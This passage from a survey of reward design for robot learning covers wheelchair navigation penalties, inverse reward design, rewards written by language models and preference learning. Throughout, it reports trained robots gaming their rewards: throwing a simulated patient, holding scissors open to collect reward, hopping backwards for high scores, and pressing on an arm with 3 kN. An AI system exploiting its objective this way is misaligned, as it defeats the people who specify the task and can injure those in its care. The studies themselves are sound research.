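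Vu and Liu (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a robot that can stay ahead of, beside or behind a walking person, and trained a policy to choose its position. A weighted sum of each position's distance from the person, distance from the robot and closeness to obstacles could also guide that choice. However, they point out that the right weights usually depend on the environment, so tuning them by hand for every setting is impractical.

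That policy still learns from a hand-written reward, which gives 50 for each step close to the person and −200 for each step too near an obstacle. Vu and Liu describe this as giving safety strict priority. But five steps close to the person outweigh one step too near an obstacle, unless coming too near ends the attempt. At 30 decisions a second, five steps take only a sixth of a second. A separate controller helps keep the real robot at a safe distance. In simulation, the robot failed in 14% of trials, sometimes because it got trapped among obstacles and lost the person.

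The success of a reward for getting closer to a destination can also depend on the layout of the room. In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to move a simulated person from a bed to a wheelchair. In one version, the wheelchair was further away, with an obstacle in the way. With a reward for reducing the person's distance from the chair, only one of five training runs succeeded. In two runs the robot learned to throw the person into the air, and in another it learned to carry them upside down by the ankles.

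Miller and colleagues' own method rewards progress only while the robot stays close to the person, and it includes a suggested path for the person's body. All five runs with this method produced a similar, more careful carry. The method also gave the robot better information about the person's position, so the reward doesn't explain all of the improvement. The suggested path has to suit the room, so a different arrangement of bed, obstacle and chair needs a new path. The researchers had arranged the scene for a mannequin 155 cm tall, and their compact wheelchair fit simulated people near 180 cm poorly.

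### One certain bump or a chance of getting stuck

In these cases, better measurements or a new path might be enough. Littman and colleagues' navigation problem is harder, because no size of penalty for contact produces the behaviour they want. It is easiest to follow with a wheelchair that drives itself from the bedroom to the kitchen and has two routes:

- On the *narrow route*, the chair always bumps a door frame for one step and then arrives.
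- On the *cluttered route*, the chair gets stuck against an obstacle with probability p and stays there. Otherwise it arrives without touching anything.

The user wants the best chance of arriving without any contact. That chance is zero on the narrow route and 1 − p on the cluttered one, so the cluttered route is better whenever p is less than 1.

Now suppose the reward is 1 for arriving and −r for each step in contact. This is the usual form. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of robots that learn to move among people, found arrival rewards and collision penalties in every work it covered. Counting from the first step after the choice, the expected returns are:

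narrow route: −r + γ

cluttered route: (1 − p)γ − p × r/(1 − γ)

The last term is the cost of being stuck forever, r + γr + γ²r + …, multiplied by the chance that it happens. The cluttered route has the higher return only if

r(1 − p/(1 − γ)) > pγ

With γ = 0.8 and p = 0.1, this becomes 0.5r > 0.08, so r has to be more than 0.16. With p = 0.3, it becomes −0.5r > 0.24, which no positive r satisfies. The engineer would have to make r less than −0.48, which would reward the chair for hitting things.

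A larger penalty doesn't help because it applies to both routes. The narrow route has exactly one step of contact, while the cluttered route has an average of p/(1 − γ) steps, with later steps counted for less. Once that average reaches 1, any contact penalty counts at least as heavily against the cluttered route as against the narrow one.

The table shows how large r has to be when γ = 0.8.

| Chance of getting stuck | r must be more than |
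|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 0.19 | 3.04 |
| 0.20 or more | no value works |

If an engineer tunes r to 0.2 in a home where p is 0.1, the wheelchair will choose the right route, but with the same setting it will bump the door frame on every trip in a home where p is 0.15. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives an example of the values engineers choose, with a reward that includes 1 for arriving, −0.05 for hitting an obstacle and −0.5 for hitting a person. In the wheelchair example, a penalty of 0.05 works only while p is below about 0.048. Making the penalty ten times larger raises that limit only to about 0.15.

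Robots usually train with a discount factor closer to 1, which makes the problem worse. At 0.99, the value PulseRide uses, being stuck forever carries the same penalty as 100 bumps, and no positive r works once p reaches 0.01. Raising the discount factor so that the robot plans further ahead therefore also lowers the risk at which the penalty stops working.

In a real home, somebody would eventually free the chair, so the result also depends on how soon help arrives. Suppose each step lasts two seconds, γ is 0.99, and the trip ends when a helper frees the chair. If help comes after 20 seconds, a workable penalty exists when p is below about 0.10. If help takes 200 seconds, p has to be below about 0.016. The same reward could suit a care home with staff nearby and fail for someone who lives alone.

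Many wheelchair users would disagree with the goal in this example. Getting stuck is much worse than scuffing a door frame, and with a 30% chance of getting stuck, most people would probably accept the bump. The goal makes more sense for someone who has just had hip surgery, for whom any knock could be serious. The penalty doesn't distinguish between these users, so the chair chooses the bump when the chance of getting stuck is high, whether or not the person would agree.

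### Charging for the first contact only

Littman and colleagues' solution is to record whether the chair has already hit something and to apply the penalty only the first time. Being stuck then costs r instead of r/(1 − γ), and the cluttered route wins if

r > pγ/(1 − p)

For each p below 1, a large enough penalty now works, but how large still depends on the home. With γ = 0.8, r has to be more than 0.34 if p is 0.3, and more than 7.2 if p is 0.9.

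To remove this dependence, the engineer must also withhold the arrival reward after any contact. The narrow route then earns −r and the cluttered route earns (1 − p)γ − pr, which is higher for every p below 1, even if r is zero. Littman and colleagues' geometric LTL formula for the task works this way, because any contact before arrival counts as failure. At one point they write that the formula favours the narrow route, but by their own definitions it favours the cluttered route.

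Ending the attempt at the first contact has the same effect. *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) trains a small vehicle this way, with a penalty of 50 for contact. The method is simple, and it needs no extra memory because nothing happens after the contact. But a wheelchair that has bumped a door frame still has to get its user to the kitchen, and a robot whose training attempts always stop at the first bump gets no practice at continuing after one.

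With the extra entry in its state, the chair can continue after contact and earn a smaller reward for arriving. If that reward is 0.5 and there is no other penalty, the chair takes the cluttered route whenever p is below 0.5. Above that, it accepts the bump. This seems closer to what most users would want, and the engineer can ask each user how much a bump should matter.

### One reward for several homes

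A Markov reward can still work in that home, despite the failure at p = 0.3. If the state records where the chair is, the engineer can penalise contact with the door frame but not with the obstacle. The cluttered route then scores much higher. But this reward doesn't penalise the worse of the two accidents, and it works only because the engineer knows where the problem lies.

Suppose a second flat is a mirror image of the first, with the door frame on the right and the trap on the left. Let L be the penalty for contact on the left and R the penalty for contact on the right, with γ = 0.8 and p = 0.3. The first flat requires L − 1.5R > 0.24, and the second requires R − 1.5L > 0.24. Adding these gives −0.5(L + R) > 0.48, so at least one penalty would have to be negative, which would reward contact. No single pair of penalties therefore works in both flats, even though each flat has a pair that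 works there.

A similar conflict explains Abel and colleagues' result that a task may have a suitable reward in each home but no single reward that suits all of them. In a household version of their example, a wheelchair has two buttons, A and B, and can be at the window or at the door. The task is to press A at the window and B at the door.

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Button A | stay | move to the other place |
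| Button B | move to the other place | stay |
| Where the correct policy ends up | window | door |

In the first flat, a reward of 1 when the chair is at the window and −1 when it is at the door makes the correct policy best. In the second, the engineer has to swap the two numbers. No single reward that depends only on the chair's position works in both flats, because it would have to rank each place above the other.

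The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. In this example, an engineer could reward the correct button presses directly, and that reward would work in both flats. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that also depend on actions, but they don't prove it. The task is also artificial, since people rarely care which button a robot presses. Skalse and Abate's example of a pantry door that locks behind the robot in one flat but not the other is a more practical reason to doubt that one reward can suit every home.

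If the engineer can list the homes in advance, Abel and colleagues' method for finding rewards still works. It combines the conditions from all the homes and either returns one reward that satisfies them or reports that none exists. In the wheelchair example with a single penalty r and γ = 0.8, a home with p = 0.05 requires r above 0.053 and one with p = 0.15 requires r above 0.48, so any r above 0.48 works in both. If a home with p = 0.25 is added, no r works in all three. The method also requires the transition probabilities for every home, which a manufacturer selling wheelchairs to the public won't have.

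### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot shouldn't take its reward literally in places the designer never considered. In their example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She wants the robot to arrive quickly and avoid grass where it can. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't account for it, and a robot that maximises the reward may drive into the lava.

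The robot should instead treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. More exactly, the probability that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in that environment)

where β is larger for a more skilful designer. The robot starts with a range of possible true rewards and uses this formula to work out how probable each one is, given the reward it received.

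Suppose an engineer tests a self-driving wheelchair in a flat with a rug. The engineer can write a reward that makes the chair cross the rug or one that makes it go round. Crossing is worth 1 to the user if the rug is harmless and 0 if it catches in the wheels. Going round is worth 0.5 in either case. With β = 2, the engineer writes the reward for crossing with probability e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.73 if the rug is harmless, and 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 if it isn't. A chair that starts with even odds and receives this reward should put the chance that the rug is harmless at 73%.

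The flat has no stairs, so the engineer would have written the same reward whether or not stairs were dangerous. The reward therefore provides no evidence about stairs, and the chair still assigns even odds to their being dangerous. The method's main benefit is that the robot can identify which parts of its reward the designer has effectively tested.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then have the robot plan for the worst case. Suppose a robotic wheelchair is in a new building where the shortest route goes down a flight of stairs. Taking the stairs earns 0.9 if they are harmless and −99.1 if they aren't, while a longer route down a ramp earns 0.7 either way. The ramp has the better worst case, so the wheelchair takes it.

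"Inverse Reward Design" tests a method that infers the possible true rewards behind the one a designer wrote. The tests used small grid worlds where the designer's training map had only dirt, grass and a target, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the hardest version, the robot had no label for each kind of ground, only 50 numerical readings. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. Both did worse when the designer's reward relied on a program that sorted the ground into the three familiar kinds. That program could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to infer the possible true rewards from behaviour planned on ground the program had already sorted, which made the inference harder.

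Planning for the worst case makes a robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so a wheelchair might avoid a new lift that its user would love. The result also depends on what the robot compares its options with. If the comparison is with staying where it is, the robot will tend to stay put when it is very unsure, which is reasonable in a hallway but dangerous halfway across a road. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect asking the designer questions to be an important part of the solution.

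The method also works well only if its candidate rewards include one close to the true reward. In the home where p is 0.1, penalties of 0.2 and 0.5 both lead the wheelchair to choose the cluttered route, so the chair can't tell which one the engineer meant. In the home where p is 0.15, the two penalties favour different routes, and a chair that detects this could ask. But if the candidates include only penalties charged for every step of contact, none of them gives the right answer at p = 0.3. The method would need to include rewards that depend on whether contact has already occurred.

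### When there may be no true reward to recover

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer has a true reward in mind that applies in both the old environment and the new one. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that there may be no such reward, because people choose rewards according to their beliefs about what the robot can do, and those beliefs may be wrong.

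Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example with two switches, one leading to a safe outcome and the other to an unsafe one. Suppose, similarly, that a wheelchair user's daughter thinks the left door leads to a ramp and the right door to steps, but it is the other way round. She rewards the robotic chair for going through the left door, and it goes to the steps. Rewarding it for going through the right door would have taken it to the ramp, but given what she believed, that reward would have been wrong. They conclude that sometimes no reward is right both in the robot's actual environment and in the environment as the person imagines it.

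This depends on attaching the reward to the choice of door. The outcomes in the example allow no further actions, so the paper's notation has no way to reward them. If the daughter could reward the chair for reaching the ramp, one reward would be right in both cases, since she would expect the chair to go left and it would correctly go right. The example is a good reason to reward outcomes instead of methods where possible, but weaker evidence that people's true rewards don't exist. The argument matters most for rewards that contain hints about method, which are common in practice.

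Mechergui and Sreedharan propose that the robot should work out what the person expects to happen. An *expectation* limits how often the robot visits certain states. "Never go to the steps" means a frequency of zero, and "get to the ramp" means a frequency above zero. A reward is wrong if maximising it in the real environment can break an expectation. People still write a reward in the usual way, and the robot uses it as follows:

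1. Find all the best policies under that reward in the environment as the person imagines it.
2. Treat states that none of these policies visits as possibly forbidden, and states that all of them visit as possible goals.
3. Look for a policy in the real environment that reaches every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state.
4. If there is none, ask about a state that causes the difficulty, such as "Do I need to avoid the right-hand door?"
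5. Use the answer to update the lists, and repeat until a policy works or it is clear that none can.

Given the daughter's instruction, the chair starts by treating the steps and the right door as possibly forbidden, and the ramp and the left door as possible goals. No real route meets all four conditions, so the chair asks her about them. If she says that it must reach the ramp and avoid the steps, but that either door is fine, it can go through the right door.

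In tests on five kinds of grid world with up to 144 squares, the method asked between 1 and 14 questions on average. It always finished within a few minutes and guaranteed that its policies broke no expectations. Mechergui and Sreedharan compared it with a simplified version of inverse reward design, whose policies broke between about one and six expectations on average. The simplified version couldn't ask questions and didn't calculate how probable each reward was, so the comparison mostly shows the benefit of asking. A program that knew the correct answers replied to the questions, whereas a real person might be unsure or not know which door the chair's question referred to.

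The method also assumes that the robot knows what the person believes about the environment. The wheelchair would have to know that the daughter had confused the two doors, in which case it could tell her. The method further assumes that the person can work out the best policies for a reward, which is doubtful given how many experts in the Hungry Thirsty study wrote rewards that failed.

Stating expectations as frequencies doesn't settle the choice between the two routes to the kitchen either. If later steps count for less (γ = 0.8) and p = 0.3, the chair spends 16% of its time in contact on the narrow route and an average of 24% on the cluttered one. A limit of 20% would therefore allow the narrow route, where a bump is certain, and rule out the cluttered one, where the chair usually avoids contact altogether. A limit of zero would rule out both, and the chair would have to tell its user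 that it can't promise a trip without contact. To choose the route with the better chance of avoiding contact, it would still need to remember whether it had already hit something.

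## Rewards written by language models or learned from people

Engineers wrote the rewards discussed so far by hand, and many of the failures began with a badly guessed penalty or a term that nobody thought to include. Language models can now write reward programs, and robots can learn rewards by watching people or by asking them which of two attempts they prefer. These approaches avoid some of the engineers' mistakes, but most still produce a scalar function, so they help much less with failures that come from that form.

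### The automated loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design (2026)* describes a loop that most systems for writing rewards share:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes one or more reward programs.
2. Software checks that each program runs. Some systems also check that it scores recorded successes above recorded failures.
3. A learning algorithm trains a policy with each reward.
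4. The system evaluates each policy, either with the simulator's own measure of success or by showing frames of video to a vision-language model.
5. The system keeps the best reward, or several good ones, and the language model revises the code in light of the results.

Eureka, a system from 2023, made this approach well known, and later systems still use it as a baseline. In one run, the language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated arm that had to press a button. The policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the language model figures on how each term in that reward had changed during training.

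This is the designer's routine of training, watching and adjusting, with a machine doing the work. In symbols, the search looks for the reward R that makes the average of

F(A(R))

as large as possible. A(R) is the policy that training produces with reward R, and F is the score that the policy gets. Somebody still has to supply F. For a button, F can be the share of attempts in which the arm presses it. For a bath, somebody has to decide whether wiping 30% of the markers counts as success, and the search will then look for rewards that produce that.

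### Six methods on the same tasks

The paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark that can run 14 published methods. Its main comparison covers six of them on simulated tasks from four collections: tabletop jobs for a robot arm (Meta-World), simple moving machines (Gym MuJoCo), care tasks (Assistax), and walking and crawling for a humanoid (HumanoidBench). Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose AI model, wrote all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, from five rounds of eight rewards, while the sixth used only one reward per round.

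The methods performed similarly. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines promising ones, was the strongest on every collection except HumanoidBench, and no other method was consistently better than the rest. The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices and found only four that clearly helped, including summarising the feedback for the language model.

Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. A language model that revises a bathing reward five times may therefore still be choosing how many newtons of force to accept for each additional marker wiped.

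They also measured how far each generated reward was from the task's hand-written one. A distance of 0 means that two rewards favour the same policies, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On the tabletop tasks, three of the four methods tested this way stayed at about 0.2, and the average distance grew slightly over five rounds for all four. Being closer to the hand-written reward didn't predict a better task score. Many different rewards can train a robot well, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but an improving task score is not evidence that the search is getting closer to a correct statement of the task.

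### Three thousand newtons

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips of trained robots to check whether high scores meant good behaviour, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so in the way they would expect. The table compares their ratings of completion with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 means the raters and the benchmark ranked the clips in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

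| Tasks | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlation for Assistax may not reflect a flaw in the benchmark. The arm often reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. The raters therefore gave credit that the simulator, which measures contact directly, did not. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76.

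The humanoid's scores, by contrast, were too high. Nine of the 67 filmed policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much. This showed that the strange gaits came from a flaw in the reward and weren't just a quirk of the learning algorithm.

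In one Assistax task, a robot scratches a person's itch. One policy scored well on the task reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a separate reward for the person's preferences, which the search had not used to choose between candidates. Adding that reward to the search would help, but its form also matters because, with Assistax's default force range, the preference score is already practically zero at 20 newtons and would barely fall further at 3,000.

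The two raters wrote the paper, and their ratings can't substitute for patients' ratings. They also agreed much less about naturalness than about completion. But the simulator measured the force, so that result doesn't depend on their judgement.

Replacing the raters with a vision-language model would not solve the problem. The model's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average for policies with high scores, nearly twice as much as for weaker policies. A search guided by these ratings would therefore become less reliable as the robots' policies improved.

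### How often generated rewards fail

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted two kinds of failure among reward functions generated for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. With some, the robot learned almost nothing, so both its reward and its success rate stayed near zero. With others, the robot earned a high reward while failing the task.

| Method | Taught almost nothing | High reward without success |
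|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP, a later method | 12.6% | 4.7% |

In one case, a robot had to open a pair of scissors and was rewarded partly for how open they were. It held them slightly open and kept collecting the reward. These percentages cover all the rewards the methods generated, not only the final selections. The search can discard a bad reward when it has a reliable measure of success, but without one, the scissors reward would appear to work very well.

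Yang and colleagues' method uses data from earlier tasks to find which reward terms affect success, and tells the language model to leave out the others. They tested the resulting rewards on recordings of a real robot under human control, with 25 successes and 25 failures for each of three tasks. In pairs of one success and one failure, the rewards scored the success higher about 96% of the time, compared with 54% for rewards from a language model without this help. This is a useful check before training, but a robot trained on a reward can exploit it in ways no human operator would have tried.

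Rewards written by a language model can also have the same flaws as those written by an engineer. In one grid-world test in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a generated reward gave an agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving forward forever would earn a total of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, twice a reward of 1 for reaching the goal immediately.

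Feedback about such mistakes can help. On a task with a key and a locked door, success rose from 58% with a single attempt at writing the reward to 98% after revisions. But the revisions came with a list of common mistakes, which the single attempt lacked. In a later test that gave both the same guidance, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revising, so the guidance may matter as much as the revisions.

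In *Residual Reward Models (2025)*, a language model wrote a walking reward as a weighted sum of forward speed, upright posture and height. These were the right terms to include, but the sum penalised walking faster than 1 metre a second and in effect rewarded the robot for not walking. The paper's method learns a correction from people's preferences and adds it to the written reward. In this case, the correction first had to cancel part of what the language model had written.

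Generated reward code can also be correct about everything it measures and still miss important parts of the task. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning (2026)* warns that this can happen when the available variables leave those parts out. If the simulator has no variable for whether a patient has asked the robot to stop, a language model can't use one in the reward, however accurately it can describe nursing practice.

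### Watching the robot and splitting the task

Language models write better rewards when they get more informative feedback. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to divide an instruction into subtasks, watch videos of the trained robot and explain where each subtask went wrong. The model then revises the subtasks and the reward.

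In their main example, a simulated humanoid has to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package to the target, which counted as success. An early reward from the new system led the robot to lean its torso on the package. The vision-language model noticed the weak contact from the hands, and the revised program used this quantity:

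contact with both hands = the smaller of left-hand contact and right-hand contact

It then multiplied the reward for moving the package by that quantity. Suppose left-hand contact is 0.8 and right-hand contact is 0. If the program used their average, 0.4, the robot could still earn some reward for pushing with one hand. Because the program used the smaller value, 0, the robot earns nothing for moving the package until both hands touch it. In a weighted sum, faster movement could have made up for the missing contact.

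Lee and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered on two tasks, this one and plugging in a charger. In the table, "alignment" measures how well the behaviour matched the instruction, from 0 to 1.

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also starts from the previous best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also analyses video | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also divides the task into subtasks | 0.84 | 1.00 |

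Video analysis accounted for most of the improvement in alignment. Subtasks mainly helped the robot finish the task, probably because the reward could separately credit the delicate step of inserting the charger.

On four humanoid tasks, the full system reached an alignment of 0.70, against 0.47 for Eureka, although Eureka succeeded slightly more often. However, another AI model gave the alignment scores after watching videos. BIRD's results are a reason to treat these scores with caution, since forces and speeds are hard to judge from video. For example, it is harder to see that a robot is pressing too hard on an arm than that it is pushing a package with both hands.

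Dividing the task also doesn't resolve conflicts between its parts. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it at the basket. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy a record of its current subtask, as a reward machine does with its memory state.

### Rewarding the choice of the next subtask

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) builds some memory into the reward. The robot has a fixed list of subtasks, such as "pick up an egg", and two reward programs. One scores the choice of the next subtask, given the current state and the previous subtask. The other scores each movement, given the current subtask. The paper proves that this form can express some instructions that an ordinary reward over states and actions can't.

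The language model GPT-4o wrote rewards of both kinds for three simulated tasks, each with an instruction about order. Of the rewards with which the robot completed its task, the table gives the share that also produced the best possible score for order.

| Instruction | Can an ordinary reward express it? | Ordinary reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver all supplies of one type before starting another | no | 12.5% | 76.9% |
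| Alternate between apples and eggs | no | 0% | 87.5% |
| Chop the salad ingredients in a given order | yes | 10% | 92.9% |

For the instructions about supplies and apples, an ordinary reward can't use the previous subtask because the state doesn't record it. The language model often referred to a nonexistent variable for the last delivered item, so the program failed. At other times it guessed the last item from the robot's position. The 12.5% that followed the instruction about supplies did so by coincidence.

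Unlike in the other two tasks, the state in the salad task already records which ingredients the robot has chopped, so an ordinary reward could have worked. But that reward needed complicated coordinate checks to tell what the robot was chopping, and only one generated program got them right. The two-level form therefore made a suitable reward easier to write for the salad, while the other two tasks couldn't have had one without it.

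Thirty people, 15 for each task, also watched videos of the supplies and salad robots and rated from 1 to 5 how well the robots followed the instructions. For the supplies, the average rating for order was 4.76 with the two-level reward and 2.42 with the ordinary one. For the salad, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. All the experiments were in simulation.

Remembering only the previous subtask is enough for "vacuum, then mop" if the robot mops immediately after vacuuming. If it first waits for someone to leave the kitchen, the previous subtask is "wait", and if the state records only whether the floor is dry, the reward can't depend on whether the robot vacuumed. Longer instructions still need a state that records the relevant earlier steps. Somebody also has to provide the list of subtasks, and the robot can't choose to apologise if "apologise" isn't on the list.

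### Rewards from people's remarks

*ROSETTA* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that writes rewards from what people say after watching a robot. A vision-language model turns a vague remark into a specific goal and plans the stages to reach it, then another language model writes the reward code. For example, when someone asked a robot to put the light-coloured items in one bin and the dark ones in another, the system took this to mean the fruit (an apple and an orange) in one bin and a baseball and a tennis ball in the other.

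The robot then trains with several versions of the reward. The person watches the results, picks a favourite and can make another remark, which may change the goal completely. Each person gave up to four remarks in a row.

Across 116 remarks, the average success rate was 87%, and people were satisfied with 86% of the results. These figures look almost identical, but they measure different things. Success means that the robot achieved the goal that the system wrote, while satisfaction means that the person liked what they saw. The difference is clearer when short and long tasks are separated:

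| | Success rate | People satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 80 remarks about short tasks | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| 36 remarks about long tasks | 82.2% | 88.8% |

In one long task, the robot succeeded in 60% of attempts, but the person gave it a satisfaction score of 100 out of 100. Someone who sees one good attempt may not know how often the robot fails. Letting people choose their favourite version probably raises satisfaction too.

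The two measures can also differ in the other direction. When the researchers removed the step that interprets remarks, *ROSETTA* still produced rewards that robots could learn from. But when a remark was unclear, the later steps sometimes returned the old reward unchanged, so the robot could succeed at the previous task without doing anything the person had just asked for.

Small errors can carry over from one reward to the next. In one case, the reward code set the gripper's target 10 cm too high above an apple. The robot learned the task anyway, partly by luck, so the language model copied the error into the next reward. This time the robot never lowered its gripper far enough, and both success and satisfaction were zero.

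The tests also left out some of the requests that are hardest for a reward to express. Participants were not supposed to refer to the past, because the reward program had almost no access to it. One excluded example was "pause your gripper 2cm above the sphere, then continue down". The most successful robots paused above the sphere and never moved again. If the state doesn't record whether the pause has happened, stopping above the sphere earns the same reward after the pause as before it. Participants were also told to avoid asking for several goals at once. The 86% is therefore little evidence about multi-step instructions that depend on memory, or about families who want different things.

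### What demonstrations leave open

A robot can also learn a reward without anyone putting it into words. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a person demonstrates a task and the robot looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study a common difficulty with this method. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table, concentrating on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the laptop doesn't matter or the person was too busy with the cup to think about it.

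Their model describes each demonstration by its *features*, such as the cup's tilt and its closeness to the laptop. The probability that a person gives a particular demonstration is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

where φ is the total of a feature over the demonstration, θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how consistently they attended to it. If β is zero for the laptop, its term disappears whatever the value of θ, so the demonstrations contain no information about how much the laptop matters.

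The robot looks for such gaps in the variation between demonstrations. Suppose the cup passes the laptop at 10, 40, 25, 60 and 15 cm. The variance is

(20² + 10² + 5² + 30² + 15²) / 4 = 412.5

which corresponds to a typical spread of about 20 cm. Whether this is large depends on the table and the task, so Merker and colleagues simulate robots that do and don't try to control each feature. Suppose a spread like this is six times as likely when nobody is controlling the distance. If the robot started with even odds, it should now put the chance that the person wasn't attending to the laptop at 6/7, or 86%.

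The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. If the person now keeps the cup well away from the laptop, that distance matters to them, but if it still varies, they probably don't care. When the robot combines the two sets of demonstrations, it gives each set more weight on the features the person was paying attention to at the time.

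Targeted questions recovered people's rewards better than random questions or collecting more demonstrations, both in simulation and in a study with a real robot arm. People also gave more informative demonstrations after an explanation than after just watching what the robot had learned.

The robot can ask only about features on a list, which a language model helps to narrow down. If nobody lists "coffee dripping on the papers", the robot won't ask about it. Variation can also be uninformative. If the laptop always sits in a far corner, its distance from the cup will hardly change whether or not the person is thinking about it. Inverse reward design has a similar limitation, as in the flat without stairs. With Merker and colleagues' approach, though, the robot can ask about a gap it finds.

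### Learning from comparisons

Some people can't demonstrate a task, but can say which of two attempts they prefer. A robot can learn from their answers by assuming that the probability of preferring attempt A to attempt B is

1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is the total reward of an attempt. If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, the formula predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward until its predictions fit the answers as well as possible.

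A person's choice between two options doesn't show why they prefer it, though. Suppose an old man compares pairs of washes, and the one he prefers is always both gentler and slower. His choices fit a reward for gentleness, a reward for slowness or a mixture of the two. A robot that learned the reward for slowness might later choose a long, rough wash over a short, gentle one.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, 2026) lets people add a reason to their preference, such as "because it avoids collisions". Training uses the reason to identify which aspect of the attempt the preference depends on. When conditions changed after training, the learned reward was up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of earlier methods, and robots trained with it performed up to twice as well on new tasks. In the old man's case, "because it pressed less hard" would separate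 gentleness from speed without a new set of comparisons.

### What a better author can't fix

Learning from people can improve a reward function's weights and reveal missing terms. But a learned reward that still assigns one number to each state and action has the same limits on what it can express.

The instruction to vacuum the kitchen and then mop it is the clearest example. Let v, m and w be the rewards for vacuuming, mopping and waiting. If the state records only whether the floor is dry, "vacuum, mop, wait" and "mop, wait, vacuum" both total v + m + w without discounting. The formula for comparisons then predicts that people will choose each half the time. Even if all of a thousand people asked prefer to vacuum first, no values of v, m and w can change that prediction.

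Comparisons don't resolve conflicts between people either. The father and daughter described earlier scored the slow wash 10 and 0, the quick wash 0 and 10, and the compromise 4 each, so they disagree about which routine is better in every pair. If they answer equally often, each routine wins half its comparisons and the robot learns to value all three equally, even though only the compromise gives both of them something. If the father answers more questions, his preferences get more weight, although nobody chose to give them more, and the robot learns to favour the slow wash.

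A learned norm can also remain a penalty that a large enough reward outweighs. Suppose a carer always knocks before entering a bathroom, but in the demonstrations she never stood to gain more than 6 points by walking in without knocking. Her behaviour fits a penalty of 10 about as well as one of 1,000. A robot that learned a penalty of 10 would walk in without knocking whenever it stood to gain 11 points.

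Some learned and generated rewards escape the limit on memory. Hwang's method scores a whole attempt, so the score can in principle depend on the order of events. The reward programs in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* can store information from one step to the next, for instance to give a bonus only once. But the policy needs the same information, or it can't act differently after vacuuming. LIMEN, which BIRD includes but didn't test in its comparison, uses a language model to design both the policy's inputs and its reward. If those inputs can include a record of the past, this seems a more promising way to handle instructions about order than further adjusting the weights.

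### What robot researchers use now

Reward programs are still standard for training in simulation, where software can read every position and force directly. Lee and colleagues, working at Meta, write that well-known successes, such as four-legged robots crossing rough ground, relied on rewards that people designed and tuned for each task. Their alternative still uses a reward program but changes who writes it.

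One reason is speed. For each tabletop task, their system trains 20 policies for 50 million steps each, a billion in total. If a large learned model took a tenth of a second to judge each step, one copy would need more than three years, and a hundred copies about 12 days. A short program can judge a step almost instantly. Lee and colleagues add that learned reward models are hard to correct when a robot misbehaves, whereas an engineer can read and edit a program.

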